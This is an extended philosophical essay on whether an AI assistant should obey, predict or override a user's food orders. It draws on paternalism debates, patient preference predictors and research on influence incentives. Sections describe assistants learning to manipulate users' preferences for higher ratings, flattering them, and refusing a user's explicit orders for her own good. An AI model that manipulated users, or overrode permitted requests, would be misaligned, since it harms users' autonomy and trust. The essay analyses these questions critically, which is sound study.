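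Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), avoids this by treating the informed person as an adviser and asking what she would want her actual, less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. This advice is based on Lonnie's own concerns rather than a stranger's idea of the good life. An assistant with a detailed user model and a good grasp of medicine seems like a candidate for the role of adviser.

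David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether such an adviser is possible. To rank the lives open to Alice, the adviser must know what each would be like to live, but some experiences depend on not having had others. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what it is like to live contentedly in a closed religious community, for example, so an adviser who knows them all cannot experience that life as a believer does. Having the adviser live each life in turn, with her memory erased in between, only postpones the problem, because she must remember all the lives at the end to compare them.

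In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. What someone makes of a fact depends on her character, and taking in every relevant fact would probably change her character. The adviser might then be a person whom Alice would neither recognise nor trust, and Alice would need a reason to care what this person wants for her. Greater knowledge isn't a sufficient reason, because plenty of people know more than Alice without having the standing to speak for her.

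A defender can require less information. To advise on tonight's dinner, the adviser needs only a few facts, such as the latest blood results and how Alice will feel tomorrow if she eats the burger, and she has to compare two evenings rather than every possible life. She could take in that much and still be recognisably Alice. This answers most of Sobel's objection and a good part of Rosati's, but somebody now has to choose the facts and how to present them. A film of heart surgery and a table of risks would both leave Alice better informed, but they might lead her to choose different dinners. If the assistant can predict the effect of each, it determines her informed preference by choosing how to imagine her informed.

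### Predicting what patients would have wanted

Medicine has the most developed practical version of this view, because doctors regularly treat people who can no longer say what they want. In many places, a relative or other surrogate must make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if able and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. Surrogates often get the factual question wrong, and a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler put their accuracy at about 68%.

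*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea of a *patient preference predictor* to 2007 and describes the formal proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler made in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model could then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would choose. Critics replied that this treats a patient as a representative of her age group and religion, when respecting her requires considering her own values.

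Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version that uses the patient's own words. They begin with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most women like S would refuse it. Earp and colleagues would further train a large language model on S's emails, posts and medical records, and ideally on answers she had given to questions about treatment. The model might predict that S, unlike most such women, would want the feeding to continue. They would also have it predict how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

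Some critics object that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind S's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of relatives. If a relative reported that S had recently said what she would want, doctors would take the report seriously even if the relative had no idea why she wanted it. This is a fair reply to the objection, but the relative's report carries weight because S actually said what she would want, and a prediction from her emails is about something she never said.

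Another critic, Mainz, argues that patients may care about how others work out their wishes, and S might have hated the idea of doctors drawing conclusions from her social media. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary wherever possible and let people choose its sources. Annoni argues that autonomy involves more than getting what one prefers, which is close to Moran's point that a forecast is not a decision. The objection is sound, but it has less force in S's case than in Alice's, because S cannot decide anything now and her family and doctors can only choose between better and worse estimates.

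It is hard to tell how accurate the estimates are. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who cannot answer, and that a patient who recovers may have changed. The best available test is to ask healthy people about imaginary situations and see who predicts their answers. But those answers may not last, since about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026).

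Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, ran such a test with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, predicting whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. This supports using the predictor instead of a partner's guess, although 70.6% is only slightly above the average for surrogates in the 2006 review.

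Language models have produced similar figures. Cheng (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test of this kind on 50 synthetic patients built from real people's choices about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, caution that the 70% figure came from data in which people's preferences were much alike. It is therefore weak evidence about S, whose case depends on whether she differs from most women of her age. Newer models may well do better, but they would need to be tested on people with unusual wishes.

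Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging figure in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They asked 15 people to train an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care, and found 86.7% agreement with it. The sample is small, and people may find it easy to agree with a plausible proxy that they have just trained themselves.

Schwan, another commentator on the proposal, asked whether the system should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues opt for her values. They imagine a patient whose terror of needles would have led her to refuse an intravenous drug, and they say that doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason. This applies Railton's idea of an adviser to medical care, and it limits what the test results can show, because the tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose.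 A high score would not show that a system can tell a refusal based on someone's values from one based on fear.

Medical records raise the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the data are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A missing order may mean that a patient wants resuscitation, or that she fears doctors will give up on her too soon, and more records of the same kind will not show which.

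Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes using AI to retrieve what the patient wrote instead of generating predictions, and leaving the surrogate to interpret it. This is less ambitious, since many patients never wrote anything relevant. But a surrogate can read an old email and dispute someone else's interpretation of it, which is much harder to do with a prediction expressed as a percentage.

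### What the view means for Alice

Doctors turn to a predictor because the patient cannot answer, but Alice can. The easiest way to find out what she would want if she knew her blood results is to tell her the results. On most evenings, then, this view and the obedience view both recommend giving her the information and doing what she says. They recommend different things when there is no time to explain or when a craving stops her from weighing what she hears.

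Tonight may be such a case. The assistant has to judge whether a calm and informed Alice would want her tired self to have the burger. Her original request is good evidence that she would not, and the forecast of regret also suggests this. Her many Friday burgers suggest that she would, unless they were lapses. On the obedience view, the assistant should remind her of the rule and then order, but on this view it should refuse if it concludes that an informed Alice would want it to. This view also handles Saturday's pizza better. The rule was meant to protect her health from passing cravings, and an informed Alice would hardly want it to spoil dinner with her sister, so the assistant can order without asking.

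These results are attractive, and they depend heavily on the assistant being right about Alice. OpenAI's rule against treating a predicted decision as one already made would rule out a refusal based only on the forecast, but the view itself has no such safeguard. Someone who accepts the view still has to say how sure the assistant must be, and the lunch example shows that the answer depends on how much Alice loses when the assistant overrules her. People who believe she has a right to decide will deny that any gain in value could make up for that loss.

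A suggestion from the medical debate avoids some of these problems. Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite with approval, propose that a predictor could draft a person's instructions while she can still correct them. Alice's assistant could do the same at a quiet moment. It might propose no fast food after nine in the evening, an exception for meals with her sister, and a day's notice for any change, and she could strike out anything it got wrong. Its estimate of her informed preference would then become a stated preference that she had checked. However, people tend to accept drafts and defaults, so the assistant would still influence what Alice says she wants.

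## The view that an assistant may override users for their own good

If an assistant refuses Alice a burger because a calmer Alice would want it to, it is still trying to serve her wishes. Paternalists think an assistant may sometimes act against what Alice wants because she will be better off, even if a calmer Alice would not want it to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because they think this will benefit her. By that test, a friend who hides the biscuits because Alice asked them to is probably not being paternalistic.

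### Kinds of paternalism

Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who accepted soft paternalism and opposed hard paternalism. Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* that Feinberg thought protecting people from harming themselves is always a legitimate reason for a legal ban if their conduct is "less than substantially voluntary". He thought each person is sovereign over her own life when her conduct is voluntary.

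The usual example, from Mill, is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him go, but a hard paternalist might keep holding him.

Alice knows what is in the burger, so a soft paternalist can't appeal to ignorance. They could still argue that a craving after a long day made her order less than substantially voluntary. But voluntariness is a matter of degree. Most people are hungry when they order dinner, and anyone who treats every tired or hungry choice as involuntary can justify almost any interference as soft paternalism.

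Paternalists also differ over whether to correct people's means or their ends. Someone who cares more about safety than convenience but never fastens her seat belt has chosen poor means to her own end. A motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safe has made no such mistake, so making him wear a helmet overrules his values. An assistant that refuses Alice a burger corrects her means if she wants good health more than burgers, but it corrects her ends if she would rather have the burgers and a shorter life.

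The methods vary too. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, which uses nudges. These are ways of presenting a choice that predictably affect what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. Coercive paternalists are willing to remove an option or penalise people for taking it.

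An assistant could use any of these methods. It could set a default, such as opening the menu at the grilled fish, with the burgers two screens down. It could warn Alice that she regretted her last six burgers, or delay the order by twenty minutes in case she changes her mind. All of these leave the burger available, unless the kitchen closes during the delay. If the assistant refused to order the burger, Alice would lose the easiest way of getting it. The assistant could also act unasked, for example by cancelling an order Alice had placed herself.

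Researchers are already building agents that act on what they infer a user needs. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Dawn, which infers people's motives by watching how they use a computer. In the paper's illustration, a student wants to learn but has taken on too much, so the agent protects time for learning in her calendar. The researchers tested Dawn with 12 people, watching each for at least four days. Participants judged that actions based on their inferred motives met their underlying needs better than the comparison actions and were just as useful in the short term. Dawn only proposed these actions, but letting it carry them out unasked might take little more than a change of permissions.

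### The case for interfering

Thaler and Sunstein argue that nobody who designs a choice can avoid paternalism. Their example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever the director displays prominently. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, or she could try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein call the second policy incoherent because what the customers choose depends on how she arranges the food. An assistant faces the same problem whenever it lists dinners for Alice, and it may know how each list would affect her.

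This is a good argument for paying attention to defaults, but it does not support refusals, because the assistant has to list some dish first but never has to refuse an order. It could sort the dishes by price, or however Alice prefers. Any ranking will influence her, but it is paternalistic only if someone chose it for her good. Thaler and Sunstein could fairly reply that if two lists are equally easy to produce, it is odd to show her the one that will leave her worse off.

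The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She accepts the same evidence about human error but thinks nudges are too weak, since people can ignore them and go on harming themselves. She would ban cigarettes, arguing that if smoking defeats a person's own long-term aims, preventing it helps that person get what they want. She supports a ban only if the activity really conflicts with people's own long-term ends, the ban works, it does more good than harm, and no other measure would achieve the same result more efficiently. Conly also denies that such laws are disrespectful, since everyone reasons badly at times and the laws treat people as having the limits they really have.

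Another argument, made by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that companies' training methods teach today's assistants to please people at the expense of their well-being. In a common training method, people compare replies and say which they prefer, and the model learns to produce more replies like the preferred ones. This works well for a summary or code, which people can judge immediately, but the results of advice about a marriage or a career may not appear for months.

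Anderson and colleagues give several reasons why users may approve of replies that don't serve their long-run welfare. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them and spare their feelings. Training data rarely includes later regret, so training relies on more plentiful signals. Tests based on single conversations miss harm that builds up over many. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep people talking, even when a user would be better off stopping. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth, and no single comparison between replies would reveal that harm.

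They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at longer-term outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. The assistant could start with a nudge, then challenge her directly, and suggest outside help when more was at stake. It would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to her stated goals and the evidence, and she could always overrule it.

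Anderson and colleagues compare good advisers to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets. Their proposal is much milder than the comparison suggests, since a child can't overrule a parent. It supports warnings and arguments but not refusals, and they list avoiding paternalism among their principles. They admit that defaults and labels could still steer people who had opted in. Their paper does give the paternalist a reason to doubt that obedience is neutral. An assistant that always complies may also be following a goal, that of winning the user's approval in the next few seconds.

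### What better prediction changes

A good user model weakens Mill's objection that outsiders know too little to interfere well. A ban on large burgers would also stop people who can eat them safely and without regret, but an assistant could refuse Alice only on the nights she would regret one.

Better prediction also makes force harder to justify, at least by Conly's standards, because she allows a ban only when nothing else would work more efficiently. If the assistant knows that mentioning the check-up will make Alice cancel, it doesn't need to refuse her. As user models improved, a paternalist who followed Conly's conditions would therefore refuse users less often and steer them with carefully chosen remarks more often, which raises the problem of manipulation instead.

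The objection that overriding people is disrespectful remains. Followers of Kant hold that adults have the right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones, whether or not the assistant's forecast is correct. Prediction may even weaken Conly's reply. A seat-belt law singles nobody out as foolish because it applies to everyone, but the assistant refuses Alice because of her own record.

Accurate prediction does not make the assistant accountable either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sunstein as saying that the design of choices should be transparent and open to public scrutiny, certainly when officials are responsible for it. Everyone in a cafeteria can see where the cake is, but only Alice sees her version of the menu, and she has nothing to compare it with. Telling her that the menu was arranged for her would let her object, but might not change what she orders. The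 encyclopedia describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default influenced people just as much when they knew that someone had chosen it for the influence defaults usually have.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, asks who has the standing to define flourishing. It mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions, but does not choose between them. It also asks to whom anyone is accountable if such a system fails or systematically disadvantages certain groups. Until somebody settles who should define flourishing, the company that trains the assistant does so by default.

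The company has its own interests as well. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), a study of what experts and users think of assistants that manage privacy settings, warns that a large technology company with bad intentions could use them to monitor, predict and influence people. A food assistant could do similar harm. If its maker earned a larger commission on salads than on burgers, Alice would find it hard to tell whether a refusal was for her health or for the commission.

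### Whether a consistent chooser lies beneath the errors

Paternalists who correct only how people pursue their goals say they use each person's own standard. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They seem to mean what people would choose if they had complete information, full attention, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, write that this treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the errors reveals what the chooser wanted. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe that such a chooser exists.

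One of their examples is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The time at which someone chooses is no reason to want a different snack a week later, so the choices look inconsistent. But this does not show whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake. Similarly, if Alice makes rules after lunch and breaks them at night, it may be unclear whether she was mistaken when she made them or when she broke them.

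Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. They give him a double called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how the fruit would affect his health, but his reasoning may still not rank one above the other. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

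They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a household that pays more than it needs to has made a mistake, because everyone can agree that the lower price is better. There is no such agreement about whether a burger is better than a salad.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot work out what someone wants from her behaviour alone. If Infante and colleagues are right, the assistant faces a worse problem, because even if it could predict perfectly what Alice will choose at noon and at ten at night, there might be no fact about which she really prefers.

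One reply from defenders of paternalism, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, drops the inner chooser and relies only on whether a person's attitudes fit together. A person's corrected preferences are those she would have if she made her attitudes consistent with as little change as possible. If Alice intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires skipping the burger, consistency requires her to intend to skip it. Yet she could also become consistent by caring less about her health, and it isn't obvious which change is smaller. It is also doubtful that staying healthy requires skipping this particular burger, because the conflict is between her health and the habit of eating burgers.

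In 2012, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended correcting people's preferences. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) gives up the idea that people have a hidden set of true preferences, but he still defends nudges. He describes Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse one night and regrets it the next morning. Policymakers can't tell whether she is a careful person who slipped or a lover of food who has not shaken off a strict upbringing. Hausman thinks they don't need to, because they can rely on rough rules about what is good for most people. For example, displaying healthier food more prominently will probably help many customers and do little harm to the rest.

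That is a sensible defence of a default, but it gives an assistant little reason to overrule Alice in particular, since rough rules have exceptions and she may be one. A user model could help identify the exceptions, but this would require some standard for what is good for her, which the rough rules were meant to make unnecessary.

Sunstein (2017) qualifies his own standard in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. He separates people who already have clear preferences from people with a self-control problem. He then adds cases in which people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or in which their later preferences depend on the nudge. In those cases, he says, their own judgement doesn't identify a single best design without further work. Sugden (2017) replies that *Nudge* switches between two readings of "as judged by themselves" and would be less persuasive if it kept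 to one. An assistant that can change what Alice wants makes Sunstein's difficult cases more common. If it can make her pleased either to have eaten the burger or to have skipped it, her later approval doesn't show which choice it should have encouraged.

A paternalist could also stop appealing to people's own standards. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate thinks a balanced diet is good for the child whatever the child wants, and doesn't claim that the child has reasoned badly. Infante and colleagues' critique doesn't apply to this position, but few adults would accept such paternalism from their own software.

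### What people want from experts

People do not always want to be left alone with a decision. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 participants. Some experts explained the options and recommended one, while others explained the options and left the choice to the person. The researchers call the first approach paternalism, but neither kind of expert took the decision away, and the researchers say they are not suggesting that people want coercion.

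In the first experiment, 196 people imagined choosing between two medical procedures, neither of them clearly better. On a seven-point scale, they rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful than the one who did not (4.58 against 4.04) and more competent (5.08 against 4.68). They rated the two doctors as about equally ethical. In a later experiment, 67.5% of the people who read about both kinds of doctor chose the one who recommended a procedure. The preference also appeared with financial advice, and when the person had not asked for a recommendation. When Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which approach patients would prefer, the physicians split about evenly.

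The last experiment used real raffles with small prizes. Before giving any advice, Kassirer and colleagues asked the 805 participants how hard they found it to choose between two raffles. Overall, participants rated the two kinds of expert about the same. Those who found the choice hard gave higher ratings and more money to an expert who made a recommendation. Among those who found it easy, this preference shrank and sometimes reversed.

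These results support an assistant that gives a clear opinion when a user is torn, but not one that refuses orders. If Alice is sure she wants the burger, she belongs to the group that valued a recommendation least.

People who design tests for assistants have been more wary of recommendations. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures how well assistants support human agency, deducts 8 points if an assistant makes an important decision for the user or pushes strongly for one option, and 4 points for subtler steering. A mild "I would choose the first" might avoid the larger penalty, but a company that wanted a high score would probably train its assistant to hold back from recommending.

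This caution has some basis. Kassirer and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations might weaken people's ability to decide for themselves over time, a possibility their experiments did not test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked an assistant whether their spending, dating or gaming was acceptable. The assistant told them what they should do, and they often adopted its standards as their own. People who already doubt their own judgement may ask for more advice, so this does not prove that the advice made them dependent.

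### Consent given in advance

Alice asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy orders, so one could call the refusal a service she requested rather than paternalism. Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi, works similarly. Employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, because giving up money they have not yet received is easier than giving up money they already have.

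Alice has now withdrawn her consent. Whether her earlier decision can still bind her depends on how to settle conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves. But some agreements are plainly better than others. If she had agreed to a specific rule that she could cancel with a day's notice, and knew that the assistant would enforce it during a craving, a refusal tonight would be close to a service she had requested. If she had only ticked a box that said "help me live well", almost any interference would fit the words, and the company would decide what they meant. Under a third arrangement, Anderson and colleagues' coach, Alice would agree in advance to hear objections but could still overrule them on the spot.

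Some philosophers justify paternalism by the consent people would give if they were suitably informed and motivated. They might say that we would all agree to seat-belt laws because we know how little weight we give to future benefits. Such hypothetical consent may be enough to justify a law that voters can repeal. It is a much weaker reason for an assistant to refuse Alice, because the assistant is only predicting that she would agree and could ask her instead.

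### What the view means for Alice

A soft paternalist would let the assistant warn Alice, and perhaps delay the order for a few minutes while it checked that she was choosing freely. If she still wanted the burger, the assistant would have to order it. Someone who follows Conly could support a refusal if eating burgers was undermining Alice's own health goals. One burger would hardly do that, so the argument for refusing would have to rest on her habit of eating them, and it would fail if a reminder worked as well. Only a paternalist willing to correct Alice's goals would refuse her after she had calmly decided she preferred burgers to good health.

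Her earlier request makes a refusal much easier to defend under any of these versions. Without that request, the assistant would be acting on its forecast alone, and the objections about disrespect, power and the company's interests would apply in full.

Whether the assistant should order Saturday's pizza depends on what the paternalist counts as Alice's good. If her good is freedom from regret, the assistant should order the pizza, because it predicts that she won't regret a meal with her sister. If her good is physical health, the assistant might refuse this pizza too, since it has the same salt and fat whether or not she regrets eating it.

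## The view that an assistant should have no incentive to change what users want

An assistant can satisfy its users by giving them what they want, or by changing them until they want what it already provides. Some researchers want developers to train assistants without rewarding them for changing what users want. This view is more about how developers score an assistant during training than about what the assistant should do when Alice asks for a burger.

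### How the incentive arises

Suppose the company behind Alice's assistant asks her each evening to rate it from 0 to 10, and trains it to earn the highest total over ten evenings. If the assistant encourages her to eat well, she gives it 6 each time. If it soothes her worries about her health instead, she finds it evasive on the first evening and gives it 5, but after that she is relaxed and gives it 9 each time. Encouragement earns 60 points and soothing earns 86, so training will tend to produce an assistant that soothes her.

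The assistant can make Alice care less about her health without anyone at the company having decided that she should, and without wanting to manipulate her or even having a concept of manipulation. Her moods and opinions affect how well it scores, much as restaurant opening hours do, except that the assistant can change her moods and opinions. In experiments, language models have learned to manipulate users in much this way.

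A system has an influence incentive when it scores best by changing the preferences of the person it serves. Carroll and colleagues define this against an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective makes those preferences develop differently from the baseline. It has to be every such policy because if one of them matched the baseline, developers could choose that one.

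The company might try to fix the score by deducting points whenever Alice acquires a bad preference, but it would first need a list of bad preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". They would rather give the system no incentive to manipulate preferences. Much of this view's appeal is that the developer, unlike a paternalist, seems able to let Alice decide what is good for her.

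### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Whether a system has an influence incentive depends on whose preferences the designer uses to score outcomes. In the DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues, the person's reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> changes with her cognitive state θ, so the designer must also supply an objective *U*(ξ) that gives a total score to each possible history ξ of situations, cognitive states and actions.

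Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. Bob scores the two actions differently depending on his state. The scores for doing nothing come from a case in the paper's appendix with the same mathematical structure.

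| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob has a reward function that scores every step, including steps at which he would be the other version. Over ten steps, natural Bob would give a total of 100 to a system that always did nothing and −1,000 to one that always showed him conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theorist would give the first −1,000 and the second 1,000. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

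Suppose the designer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his natural preferences when he judges it, and every later one scores 100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for doing nothing. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

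Someone could defend this result by saying that Bob ends up with 100 points a step from something he enjoys, which assumes that both versions of Bob score on the same scale. Natural Bob could protect himself by making his objection grow with the number of steps. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have any reason to stop.

Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences favors conversion even more. Converting him gives the higher score after a single step, because the new conspiracy theorist looks back and gives 100 to what has just happened, while an unconverted Bob would give only 10 to being left alone. The common training method in which people compare a model's replies is similar, since people judge a reply after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can lead a model to flatter people, sound authoritative or hide information.

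Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if the system first measures them while he still dislikes conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every month might not help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask the system to continue. A therapy chatbot with this objective could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them in the first session.

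A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can get him to two only by making him aim for three, which it does by frightening him about dehydration. The original Charlie would be content with the result and score it 0, but the anxious Charlie who has to live with it scores it −5. The same difficulty arises for a character, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

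### Planning further ahead

Bob's system converts him only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a developer might hope to prevent influence by limiting a system's horizon, which is how far ahead it plans. A theorem in the same paper gives some support for this. It covers finite DR-MDPs with two cognitive states and deterministic outcomes. The person starts in one state and moves to the other only if the system takes a particular influence action, which it can reach, and she can never move back.

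Let *r̄* be the average score per step over an endless future, with each step scored by the person's preferences at the time. The theorem's condition is that some policy does better on average after the influence than any policy could do without it:

*r̄*(after influence) − max *r̄*(without influence) > ε

Here ε is a small positive margin. If the condition holds, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies influence the person, because any loss from changing her happens once, while the benefit recurs at every later step. If Alice never went back to worrying, soothing her would earn 9 points an evening and encouraging her would earn 6. Even if the first soothing conversation lost 100 points instead of earning 5, soothing would have the higher total by the thirty-seventh evening. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing returns him to his natural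 state, but the arithmetic works the same way.

A short horizon also makes some kinds of influence impossible to learn. If it takes ten conversations to wear down someone's confidence, a system that trains on five at a time is never rewarded for doing so. This effect and the delayed reward both suggest that shorter horizons are safer.

Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample in which a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. She scores the clickbait higher at first, but it makes her disillusioned with the recommendations, and her later scores are lower. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later losses and shows her news. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

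Lengthening the horizon to eliminate clickbait could, however, let the same recommender learn to make people addicted. Even for a single kind of influence, lengthening and shortening the horizon may both be unsafe. In one example Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and possible but not worthwhile with two to five. Influence is the best policy with six to fifteen steps, and stops being worthwhile at sixteen because its rewards fade. A developer who tested only horizons of five and twenty steps would think the system harmless.

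### Eight ways to keep score

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows the result of applying each one to Bob, assuming he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does with Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total score, with each step judged by the person's preferences at that step | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | It rewards making people easier to please |
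| Final reward | The total score, with every step judged by her preferences at the end | Converts him, even with a horizon of one | It ignores what she wanted before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | The total score, with every step judged by her preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | It locks in early preferences, and may still change her in order to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | The total score, with each step judged by the preferences she would have had by then if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping her develop better preferences than she would have had anyway, and may still change her |
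| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that let her preferences develop as they would have done anyway | Leaves him alone | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The score of the present step only, judged by her present preferences | Leaves him alone | It can choose clickbait, and it cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | The total score, judged throughout by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on which reward function the designer picks | Someone has to pick, and the system may still move her away from the preferences it serves |
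| ParetoUD | No single total; it looks for a policy that every reward function she could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that it cannot improve for one without making it worse for another | Leaves him alone | One dissenting reward function can rule out a useful change |

Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability). It is the most interesting of the eight because it allows influence that nobody has reason to regret. If both worried and relaxed Alice would be glad she had learned to cook, the assistant may teach her, even though cooking will change what she likes to eat. The assistant may not convert Bob, because natural Bob would rate being converted below being left alone.

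Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and that in real situations the rule would probably recommend it much of the time. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and add that if a system has no way to help that all of a person's possible selves would accept, its designers might ask whether they should build it at all. That question is reasonable for a system that shows people conspiracy theories, but less so for an assistant that orders food, since some possible version of Alice would be disappointed by almost any dinner.

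### Taking away the credit for changing people

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that lets a system act freely in most respects but gives it no credit for results it achieves by changing a person. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs are delicate, but the price of a delivery is not, because a company can say exactly what it wants the price to be.

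The designer first decides what is delicate, which they write as *Z*, and picks a default action. The designer then predicts how *Z* would develop after the default action, and scores every other action as though *Z* had developed in that way:

score of action *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>default</sub>)

They call this a path-specific objective because it is based on diagrams of cause and effect, in which arrows run from the system's action to its score, some directly and some through the user's preferences. A system can have an incentive to control the preferences only if a route from its action to its score passes through them, and scoring with *Z*<sub>default</sub> removes that route.

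For Alice's assistant, the delicate part might be how much she worries about her health. If the default leaves her worried, the company scores soothing as worried Alice would, at 5 an evening for a total of 50. Encouragement still earns 60, so the assistant now does better by encouraging her. It gets no credit for the 9s, because she gives those only after it has changed her.

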